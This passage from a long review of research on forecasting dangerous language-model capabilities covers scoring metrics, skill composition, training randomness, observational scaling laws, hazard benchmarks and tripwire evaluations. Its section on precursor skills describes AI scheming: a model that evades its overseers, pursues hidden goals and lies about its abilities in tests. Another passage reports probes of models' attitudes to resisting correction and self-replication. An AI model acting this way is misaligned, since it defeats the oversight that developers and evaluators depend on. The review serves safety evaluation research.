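Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results vanished when they used the Brier score. This score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows that the score can improve even when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average,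 while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. In the same paper, performance on some tasks stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained under continuous scores.

The choice of score therefore explains many reported jumps, but not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet among the tasks that still show jumps when the score is changed. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions within a single training run, both in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo never claimed that emergence was impossible. Their strongest point is the practical one that scores that stay at zero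 may hide measurable progress. Wei and colleagues were right that smooth underlying progress does not show a forecaster at what scale models will start to succeed at the task.

### When the harm itself is all or nothing

Giving partial credit when scoring a model doesn't make the danger itself arrive more gradually. An attack that completes nine of ten necessary steps has not reached its target. The survey makes a similar objection about arithmetic, where an answer can be one token away from the correct sum and still be off by 7,000. For someone worried about successful attacks, the steep curve from all-or-nothing scoring describes the harm.

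Partial credit is still useful as a warning, because step scores begin to rise while the whole-task score is still near zero. But converting step scores into a success rate for the whole task magnifies forecasting errors. On a task of 100 steps, a model with a 98% chance of completing each step finishes 13% of the time, and one with a 99% chance finishes 37% of the time. A one-point error in the step forecast can therefore shift the task forecast by more than 20 points. This makes partial credit better for showing that a long task is coming within reach than for predicting when a model will cross a capability threshold.

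Harm may also start while the success rate on the whole task is still low. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts with a 3% chance each has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters most where failed attempts take little effort or money and go unnoticed, as with some computer intrusions, and less where each attempt uses up scarce materials.

### Complex skills as combinations of simpler ones

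The compounding example takes the steps as given. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, tried to derive how the ability to combine skills should grow as loss falls. They start from the floor in the scaling law. Only the loss above that floor, which they call excess entropy, reflects the model's mistakes.

This separation shows why a small drop in loss can mean a large change in ability. They use a published law for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

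L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The formula gives a loss of 2.11 for a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Multiplying both numbers by ten lowers the loss by only 12%, to 1.86, but it halves the avoidable loss above the floor, from 0.50 to 0.25.

Arora and Goyal then imagine that understanding any piece of text takes several basic skills, drawn at random from a very large set. For instance, understanding a sentence about city officials who refuse a permit "because they feared violence" takes grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of protests. They define a model's competence at a skill as its accuracy on questions about texts that need that skill, and define competence at a pair of skills the same way. They assume that the error rate on these questions rises and falls with the excess entropy.

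From these assumptions they prove that when the excess entropy halves, the model becomes at least as good at pairs of skills as it was at single skills. Each further halving doubles the number of skills it can combine this well, to four and then eight. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps gives the same pattern. A model with a 10% error rate per step completes ten steps 35% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate completes twenty steps 36% of the time.

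The theory predicts that models learn combinations of skills after the individual skills, and combinations of common skills before those of rare ones. The number of skills a model can combine doubles with every tenfold increase in both parameters and data. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, each doubling takes about a hundredfold increase in compute. A model can become competent at a combination it never saw in training. In one illustration, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens is competent at most groups of eight out of 10,000 skills. There are about 10³² such groups if order counts, far more than any training text could contain. A developer therefore can't rule out a dangerous combination by checking that it is absent from the training data.

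The theory is awkward to use for safety forecasts because it guarantees only a minimum level of competence. Real models may improve faster, so it gives a date by which a combination of skills should have appeared, but not the earliest date it could appear. It also covers only text like the training text, does not identify the skills, and leaves out the effect of post-training. Arora and Goyal describe emergence as slow, so the theory explains why long combinations arrive late but does not predict a sudden jump in any one of them.

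Its prediction about order has some experimental support. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as doing this and then writing the result in capitals. Skills appeared at different times in different models but in a similar order (an average rank correlation of 0.81), even where the training data differed.

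In 54 of 76 cases the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both, so an easier skill does not always give advance warning. The pattern held much less well when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed pass mark with one set relative to each model's own best score. They did not test whether combinations double in size at the rate Arora and Goyal derived.

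### Chance in a single training run

In the explanations so far, a model's size and data determine what it can do. But training also involves randomness. A *random seed* sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Models trained identically except for the seed usually reach nearly the same loss, but their skills can differ much more.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that failed. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of successful copies rose gradually. No copy succeeded below a certain size, which was well below the size at which most copies did. An ordinary scaling curve,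 with one model per size, could look smooth or abrupt depending on the random seeds.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded the loss on each answer's worst token, a continuous measure, and still found two groups. The split was therefore not a product of the scoring.

Repeating large training runs many times costs too much, so one experiment on larger models used a substitute. It took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset part of the final layers to random values in each of 80 copies, and continued training them on news text mixed with 10% questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Some copies scored near 0% because they couldn't follow the answer format, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all copies scored around or above 25%. The copies' pretraining loss varied only slightly, and its distribution had a single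 smooth peak, so monitoring it would not have revealed the split.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to ordinary language-model training, including when a skill appears. The study used Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, which it had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, and the rest learned it at widely different times. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

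They traced the jumps to *attention heads*, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses when predicting the next one. A model can copy a string only once some heads attend to the right place in the earlier text. The researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model that had just learned a task into the version saved shortly before, and this alone recovered most of the skill. They suggest that each head learns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to learn a useful pattern. Many small gains of this kind, made at different times, can add up to a smooth fall in total loss.

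For a forecaster, this randomness is a source of irreducible error. Suppose that a share q of all runs at a given size acquire a skill. A team that trains n copies can estimate q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). If q is 0.7, this error is 14 percentage points with ten copies, 4.6 with a hundred and 1.4 with a thousand. But the developer wants to know about one particular run, which will either have the skill or lack it. The expected squared error of the forecast for that run is

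q(1 − q) × (1 + 1/n).

Its square root is 0.48 with ten copies and 0.46 with unlimited copies. Averaging several copies of each small model, as van Adrichem and colleagues did, gives a better curve, but the large run's result still depends on its own random seed. The 1 therefore stays, as it does with the scatter around a straight line.

The average score across runs can also be one that no single run will get. If successful runs score 90%, failed runs score zero, and 70% of runs succeed (q = 0.7), the average is 63%. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend predicting both the likelihood that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Developers should also be careful when every copy they test lacks a dangerous skill. If ten copies all lack it, the true chance of acquiring it could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

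Randomness in training also makes it harder to tell at what size an ability emerges. Suppose that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of training runs acquire a hypothetical skill at five model sizes, each ten times larger than the last. A team that trains one model per size has a 10% chance of first seeing the skill at the smallest size, 27% at the second, 32% at the third, 22% at the fourth and 9% at the largest. Two teams could easily report emergence at sizes a hundredfold apart without either making a mistake.

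Scale may reduce the role of chance in whether a model learns a given skill. Models learned the copying task unreliably at the smallest sizes, but all ten copies learned it at 160 million parameters. Scores on broad benchmarks should also become more predictable, because they average over many skills. If a score depends equally on 100 independent abilities, each of which a run acquires with probability 0.7, its standard deviation across runs is only about 4.6 points. A harmful task that needs ten particular abilities is harder to predict, because a run that acquires each independently with probability 0.95 has all ten only 60% of the time. As easy skills become reliable, harder ones come within reach and may be just as uncertain.

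Baherwani and colleagues note that their Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters, that their tasks are elementary, and that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models and more sophisticated skills. Two results suggest that making a model larger will not always help. In Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, lengthening the sequence could turn a learnable rule into one that no model made progress on in 10,000 training steps, so luck may matter more for skills that depend on scattered details in long documents. Zhao and colleagues found that, in a counting task, widening the model over a certain range made success less likely, and widening it further made success more likely again.

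A model that by chance fails to learn a dangerous skill in pretraining may still be able to learn it later. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some models acquired an ability at a smaller size than usual after researchers fine-tuned them on the task. Post-training, or a thief with a copy of the model, could therefore add the missing skill.

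## Statistical studies across public models: observational scaling laws

Researchers fit observational scaling laws to the scores of published models, so they don't need to train a model family themselves. They can also use far more models than a single family contains. Most families come in three to five sizes, too few to show where a steep curve begins to rise.

Models that different developers train with similar amounts of compute can have very different abilities. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B took about 3.4 × 10²³. On the MMLU exam, BLOOM got 31% of the questions right, not much better than guessing, while the Qwen model got 69%. A single curve of score against compute therefore cannot fit both models well.

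Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected these figures and proposed a way around the problem. They assume that a model's score on any task depends only on a few underlying abilities, and that developers differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. A forecaster who can measure the abilities directly therefore doesn't need to know the compute.

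### From a table of scores to a formula

Ruan and colleagues first tabulated the scores of 77 base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, school science, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and pronoun puzzles in several languages.

They then applied principal component analysis, a method that replaces many correlated columns with a few weighted sums called components. It chooses the weights of the first sum to capture as much of the difference between models as possible, and those of each later sum to capture as much as possible of what remains. If Bᵢₘ is the score of model m on benchmark i, and Sₘ is the list of that model's three components, then

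Bᵢₘ ≈ γᵢ · Sₘ.

The dot means "multiply the matching entries and add them up", and γᵢ holds the weights for benchmark i. Three components explained about 97% of the variation in the table, and one of them explained nearly 80%. That component is close to a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The other two put more weight on reasoning and programming.

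The next equation links the components to compute:

Sₘ ≈ θ_f × log Cₘ + ν_f,

where Cₘ is the model's training compute. The numbers θ_f and ν_f belong to the family f and describe its efficiency. Within each family trained by a consistent recipe, general capability rose along a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The lines for the reasoning and programming components were looser.

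The last equation predicts the score Yₘ on the task of interest:

logit(Yₘ) ≈ β · Sₘ + α.

Here β and α are the same for every family, so one fit can use models from 21 families. For a single family, substituting the second equation into the third gives back the ordinary logistic curve of score against compute.

The formula for multiplying two-digit numbers shows how this works in practice. Ruan and colleagues left the maths benchmark out of this fit because it would have made the task too easy to predict. Written in terms of the other seven scores, as fractions, the result is

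logit(Y) = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00.

The formula gives an accuracy of 43% from the scores of Meta's Llama-2 7B and 88% from those of Llama-2 70B. Its largest weight is on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, although skill with pronouns presumably doesn't help with multiplication. The weights reflect which scores rose together in these 77 models, and they can make forecasts sensitive to small changes in a score. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, the weight on XWinograd is 34.27, so one extra percentage point on the pronoun test raises a forecast of 50% to 58%.

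### Tests on held-out models

Ruan and colleagues checked the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. For most tests they set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of Llama-2 7B. That left 47 models for the fit and 30 for the check, including Llama-3 70B, which took 75 times as much compute as the cutoff.

Ruan and colleagues began with four tasks that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. Even when the weaker models did little better than chance, the formula often located the point at which stronger models' scores began to rise sharply. Its errors were much smaller than those of a curve based on compute. For a further task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the formula predicted the rise in scores but not its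 exact course. Ruan and colleagues suspect that their benchmarks did not cover the skill well.

This is good evidence that some apparent jumps are steep, smooth curves that too few models had sampled, but it is weaker evidence about a skill that no existing model has. For the arithmetic tasks, many models below the usual cutoff already had near-perfect scores, so Ruan and colleagues lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its value to keep the test from being trivial. They also split the models by compute, not by date, so the fit could use Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024, to help predict BLOOM, a large one from 2022, which a forecaster in 2022 could not have done.

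The test on AI agents comes closer to the skills that worry developers. AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models on each benchmark (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the formula to the rest, none of which was better than GPT-3.5. The formula predicted the held-out scores closely, even though they were more than ten points above any score in the fit. Programming ability had the most weight on both benchmarks. But the data covered fewer than thirty models, only a few of which were in the test set. When Ruan and colleagues held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the forecasts were somewhat too low.

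The GPT-4 forecast used GPT-4's own scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it predicted one set of test results from another for a model that already existed. This can help a developer who has finished pretraining decide which dangerous skills to test for first, but it would not have told OpenAI what GPT-4 could do before training it. The researchers clarified this in the paper two months after first publishing it.

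The researchers also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to report how well these predicted later models' performance. That September they reported results for 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas for the emergent tasks predicted the new results well. On the maths benchmark the forecasts were reasonable, though "a bit off" when models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and they were consistently more accurate than forecasts based on compute. Tuning the method to the models they already had can't explain these results. However, the test covered only four months, and the forecasts still used the new models' ordinary scores as input.

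In the same update they fitted new formulas to harder benchmarks and got reasonable forecasts for graduate-level science, competition maths and a set of reasoning puzzles. They skipped two other benchmarks because all the models available for the fit scored too low to determine a curve. Forecasts of a dangerous skill could easily run into the same problem.

A fit to 12 carefully chosen models predicted almost as well as a fit to all 47, while a fit to 20 chosen at random did much worse. Testing only a quarter of the models would save a great deal of money when applying the method to expensive tests, such as simulated network attacks that cost thousands of dollars per attempt.

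### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) uses a simpler method that needs no scores from the target model. Owen fitted one curve of benchmark score against training compute to public models from many developers, with the same coefficients for every model family. Owen found the logistic curve the most accurate, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The method predicted scores averaged over many tasks fairly well and scores on single tasks much less well.

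Ruan and colleagues saw the same pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Compute alone gave reasonable forecasts of the average score, and they think averaging had cancelled much of the noise, as it did in the training experiments of Gadre and colleagues. This averaging does not help a developer forecast a single dangerous skill.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to combine the advantages of the two methods. They assume that a model's skill k depends on its number of parameters s and training tokens t:

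skill k = α_fk + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s × log t).

The b's are the same for all families, and only the starting level α_fk differs. The formula separates parameters from data because two models with equal compute may have split it differently between the two. Skills then determine benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve.

To test the method, they predicted the scores of each family's larger models on twelve benchmarks, using only that family's smallest model and all the other families. The method often beat the alternatives, including Owen's curve and a version of the component method adapted to untrained models. The data also suggested that reasoning depended mainly on model size, while knowledge of everyday facts depended on both size and data.

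To reach this accuracy, the forecaster usually needs at least one smaller model from the same family, a requirement that Maia Polo and colleagues name as the method's main limitation. A developer can train a small version first, but an outside regulator may have to wait until the developer publishes one.

| Method | What the forecaster must know about the target model | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|
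| Owen | Planned compute | Before training |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | Planned size and data, and the scores of a smaller model in the family | After training the smaller model |
| Ruan and colleagues | Its own scores on ordinary benchmarks | After pretraining |

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses 285 language models from 170 families to fit a statistical model much like Sloth. It also accounts for how much an unmeasured family might differ from the average, by treating each family's efficiency as a random draw from a normal distribution with the standard deviation set to 1 for every skill. The method can therefore give a range for an untested model, where the other methods give a single number.

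Suppose a test depends on one skill with a weight of 1, and a model of a certain size from an average family would score 20%. At the same size, a model from a family one standard deviation more efficient would score 40%, and a model from a family one standard deviation less efficient would score 8%. About a third of new families would fall outside that range. Adding more families to the fit would estimate the average more precisely but would not narrow the spread between families. The error this spread causes in forecasts for a new family can't be reduced until someone measures one of its models.

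### One general ability, or several

The dominance of a single component has worried some researchers, and Kearns argues that it largely reflects model size. Earlier psychology-style studies had found the same kind of factor. Kearns cites one by Ilić and Gignac, who narrowed a public leaderboard to 591 models and found that one factor explained 66% of the variation in scores. They called it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor that some psychologists find in human intelligence tests. A language model's scale affects nearly every score it gets, and people have no equivalent of training compute.

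If the main component mostly measures scale, it will correlate with any skill that grows with scale, and the correlation will be little help in understanding that skill. Kearns also criticises principal component analysis for making each component account for as much of the variation as possible, which produces components that fit the observed benchmarks closely but generalise less well to new ones. Kearns proposes a model in which scale influences a set of named abilities, and these abilities determine the scores, with some measurement error. On a leaderboard of open models, Kearns's model predicted benchmarks outside the fit more accurately than principal component analysis did.

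*AI Cartography* (2026) found that the general factor shared across benchmarks grew strongly with model size, while the factors specific to single benchmarks grew unevenly, and some hardly grew at all. A leaderboard curve can therefore predict an average score well but mislead about a particular skill. The paper proposes publishing a separate curve for what remains of each benchmark after removing the general factor, since an unexpected change in a dangerous skill would appear there.

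A different way to find skills that depart from the general trend is to compare their rates of improvement directly. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models of their own on three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. They divide the error in one area by the error in another and fit

G = γ × F^(Δβ),

where F is compute, γ the initial gap and Δβ the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means that the gap closes as models grow. For models trained on one of the collections, loss on MMLU's humanities questions was 3.16 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, against 2.45 for science and mathematics, a ratio of 1.29. At 10²⁰ FLOP the losses were about 1.61 and 1.56, a ratio of 1.03. The ratio therefore fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. Other gaps widened. Held and colleagues found that models fell further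 behind on Nigerian English, relative to American English, as compute increased.

### Do hazard scores follow general ability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, provide the most direct evidence on dangerous subjects. To find out which safety benchmarks measure something separate from general ability, they ran fourteen ordinary benchmarks on 24 base models and 22 chat (instruction-tuned) models, then extracted the main component of the scores for each group. This component explained 72% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models, and its correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.96 in both groups.

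They then compared this general score with results on safety tests. One was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The table gives the correlations with the sign reversed, because Ren and colleagues count knowledge of weapons as unsafe. The last two columns, calculated from the correlation r as √(1 − r²), show roughly how much of the scatter between models remains once a forecaster knows their general scores.

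| Test | Correlation, base models | Correlation, chat models | Scatter left, base | Scatter left, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.91 | 0.87 | 41% | 49% |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.88 | 0.86 | 47% | 51% |
| WMDP cyber | 0.86 | 0.87 | 51% | 49% |
| CyberSecEval 2, exploiting software flaws | 0.31 | 0.49 | 95% | 87% |

Weapons-related knowledge clearly rises with general ability, but a correlation of 0.87 only halves the uncertainty in a forecast. If the chat models' scores on the biology test have a standard deviation of 20 points, a forecast based on general ability alone would typically miss by about 10 points.

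The models also ranged from about 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP of compute, and a range that wide raises correlations. If the scatter stayed the same but the spread in the models' general ability were a quarter as wide, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to 0.40. A regulator comparing three rival frontier models would be closer to this narrower case.

General ability was much worse at predicting scores on the test of exploiting software flaws, which is closer to an attack than a knowledge test is. The small sample may be part of the reason, since with 24 models the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation can come from a flawed or noisy test. If the difference is real, though, a developer could forecast a model's knowledge of hacking fairly well but its ability to hack only poorly.

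Other tests in the same study mix ability with willingness. Base models became more likely to comply with direct requests for biochemical and chemical harm as their general ability rose (a correlation of 0.54, with the sign again reversed), but among chat models there was almost no relationship (0.04). Chat models' knowledge of the subject still rose with their general ability, so the difference is probably due to developers training them to refuse rather than to a lack of knowledge.

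The risk tests that Held and colleagues ran also provide little evidence about skill. They used 154 sets of questions written to reveal attitudes, such as whether a model would seek influence or resist correction, and measured the probability that the model gave to the risky answer. These probabilities all stayed close to 50%. Answers that favoured self-improvement, influence and self-replication became slightly more likely with scale, while those that favoured scheming or resisting correction were flat or became less likely. A model's agreement with a statement about self-replication doesn't show that it could copy itself. The models were also tiny, with at most a millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Held and colleagues could have tested whether hazardous knowledge grows faster than other knowledge by comparing weapons questions with ordinary science questions in the same way, but they did not.

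A good score on WMDP also does not show that a model could help someone cause real harm. Its multiple-choice questions include the correct answer among the options. Someone making a weapon would have to obtain materials, carry out practical steps, notice mistakes and avoid detection, and a model would have to give useful help with whichever of these the person could not manage alone. None of the studies here, including that of Ren and colleagues, measured any of this. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model would be of little help, so a forecast of WMDP scores is most useful for deciding when to begin more realistic tests.

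Developers can also break the link on purpose. If they remove texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data, the model may know much less about these pathogens than its general ability suggests. A forecast based on that ability would then be too high, at least until someone supplied the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model or letting it search the internet.

### Saturated benchmarks and new training methods

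A general score depends on the quality of its benchmarks, which become less useful as models improve. Cai and colleagues report that the organisers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that supplied much of the data for these studies, replaced its original tests with harder ones after models began to saturate them. Ruan and colleagues found that common-sense tests soon stopped distinguishing between large models, while small models could only guess at MMLU. The general component still distinguished models across five orders of magnitude, because some benchmarks were informative where others were not.

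That works only while at least one benchmark is not yet saturated. Under the published formula for AgentBoard, a model with a perfect score on all seven ordinary benchmarks would get a forecast of 59% success as an agent. Any better model would get the same forecast, because its ordinary scores could not rise further. Saturation therefore tends to make forecasts of danger too late.

Adding harder benchmarks helps, but forecasters must then connect the old scores with the new ones. Cai and colleagues had 168 models from the first version of the leaderboard and 215 from the second, with 98 in both. They used the overlap to fit all the data at once, assuming that whether a model's score was missing was unrelated to how well it would have done. They acknowledge that the overlap does not fully rule out bias.

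Changes in training also make forecasting harder. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning affected a model's ability to follow instructions far more than size or data did, while it improved reasoning in some model families and worsened it in others. Cai and colleagues treat a model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is so hard to predict. Changes in pretraining data can matter as much. Microsoft's Phi models, trained partly on model-generated text, were far more capable for their compute than the other models Ruan and colleagues studied, and they benefited from step-by-step reasoning at a much smaller scale.

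Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to models available by May 2024 and tested those models with basic prompting, so their successes predate most of the shift to large-scale reinforcement learning. They also did not correct for contamination, where benchmark questions leak into the training data. Contamination raises a model's ordinary scores without improving the underlying skills, which makes a forecast of danger too early. Heavy training on a dangerous skill would make the forecast too late. If a developer trained a model on hacking exercises for months, its hacking could improve greatly while its scores on school science and pronoun puzzles stayed the same, and a formula fitted to earlier models would miss the change.

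## Precursor skills and early signs inside smaller models

When general ability predicts a dangerous skill poorly, evaluators can test smaller or earlier models for the skill's precursors instead. If the precursors are missing, the dangerous skill probably is too.

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define a precursor strictly, as a "but for" skill without which the dangerous act would be impossible. They borrowed the idea from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to open locks, which takes skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. Before any of that, the thief must be able to see or feel the vault and hold a tool.

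Precursor skills differ in how early and how specific a warning they give. A general skill can appear long before a dangerous capability, but it also supports many harmless ones. A more specific skill is stronger evidence of danger, but a model that has it may need only a little more improvement to become dangerous. Evaluators who can't test for both kinds must choose between an early, vague warning and a late, specific one.

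Pistillo and Stix arrange precursors in zones that lead up to a red line. They illustrate this with scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the first zone, the model reasons about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it understands that others oversee it, reasons that it needs to evade them, and pursues its goals covertly. In the late zones it also lies about its abilities in tests, so it could hide the remaining steps from evaluators.

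Companies do not yet agree on which skills are precursors to dangerous capabilities. Pistillo and Stix counted eight precursors to autonomy in Anthropic's documents, seven in OpenAI's and two in Google DeepMind's, although all three lists included acquiring resources and making or sustaining copies of the model. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that standards bodies settle on one list and update it regularly.

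### A cyberattack as a set of graded tasks

Security specialists often divide a cyberattack into seven stages, using a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery), uses a flaw to break in (exploitation), sets up lasting access (installation), communicates with the compromised machines (command and control) and then carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data (actions on objectives).

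In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used these stages to design tests at Google DeepMind. They first looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take experts months. They then chose 50 unpublished practice challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks, and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

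| Level | What a challenge requires | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following basic instructions | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common weakness in a new setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining weaknesses | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several insights and a difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |

Success fell as the challenges got harder, but the model solved a hard challenge while failing 24 medium and four easy ones. Failing one easy challenge therefore did not mean that it would fail every hard one. If it had solved one more hard challenge, its success rate would have been higher on hard challenges (17%) than on medium ones (14%).

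The model's success rates also did not follow the order of the stages in an attack. It succeeded on 40% of tests of operational security, which includes avoiding detection and matters most in the later stages, compared with 30% for developing malware, 11% for reconnaissance and 6% for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at avoiding detection because those tasks depend less on long sequences of perfect syntax. Each rate is based on only a few challenges, but there is no reason to expect a model to learn the stages in the order an attacker follows.

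A model can also be dangerous without all seven skills, because a human attacker can supply the missing ones. Even a model that only speeds up the search for unknown flaws makes one of the most demanding steps much easier for people who can already do the rest. Tests therefore need to focus on the bottlenecks for a model that assists attackers, and cover the whole chain for a model that attacks on its own.

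A year earlier, Google DeepMind had published its first dangerous-capability tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and Catt, 2024). The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in the Gemini models but flagged early warning signs. For its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) traced the paths by which a model could cause severe harm and set the minimum ability a model would need to play a part. It planned "early warning evaluations", to be run often enough to give notice before a model reached that level.

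Reports on successive Gemini models partly show this order. *Gemini* (2023) reported that the strongest models could solve various entry-level hacking challenges, but that all the models struggled with longer exploration and planning. About eighteen months later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described a significant increase in some abilities, including the help a model could give to cyberattackers. Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up work on protections for its first cyber threshold, which no model reached in the additional tests. The warning came before any model was found to reach the threshold, so nobody could yet say how much advance notice it had given.

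In the same report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average on tests of AI research, but its best attempts at two tasks beat the best solutions written by experts. The average doesn't show this early sign, so evaluators who want early warning should also record the best attempts.

### Tripwires and the easier tests below them

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for a capability threshold that, once a model reaches it, commits the developer to having certain protections in place and to delaying release or further development if they are not. Karnofsky proposes six: advising a non-expert well enough that they could make a basic chemical or biological weapon; strengthening the chemical and biological weapons programmes of moderately funded states; raising such a state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services;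 greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws; making mass persuasion much cheaper; and automating AI research.

The name "tripwire" can mislead, because it refers to the dangerous capability itself, and the warning has to come from easier tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains how evaluators might build such tests for weapons advice. The ideal experiment would ask people without expertise to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody could responsibly run it. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials. They could also have a human expert play the AI in a chat to learn where advice helps most, then turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The cheapest option is a set of questions about chemistry and biology.

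Each substitute task must be strictly easier than the dangerous one, so a model that fails it is unlikely to have the dangerous skill, provided the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. A pass shows only that this test can no longer rule out the danger. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by adding protections when test results suggest that a model is near the tripwire.

This reassurance has already begun to weaken. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each published evaluations in 2025 that could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Karnofsky had anticipated the problem and proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that are practical to run. One such test would check whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult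 as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help with a real weapon, but no practical test could then establish this, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as if the danger were present.

Tests with human participants can take months, and new models may appear in the meantime. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes using studies of older models to relate harmful uplift, the extra success that people have with a model's help, to ordinary benchmark scores:

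U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ,

where U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score and the β's are weights to estimate. The benchmarks would differ by hazard. Uplift in biology might depend on following instructions and on graduate-level biology exams, and uplift in hacking on programming and security challenges. The proposal needs a lot of human data, since a formula with three benchmarks will fit any three models exactly and can be checked only against a fourth.

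### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

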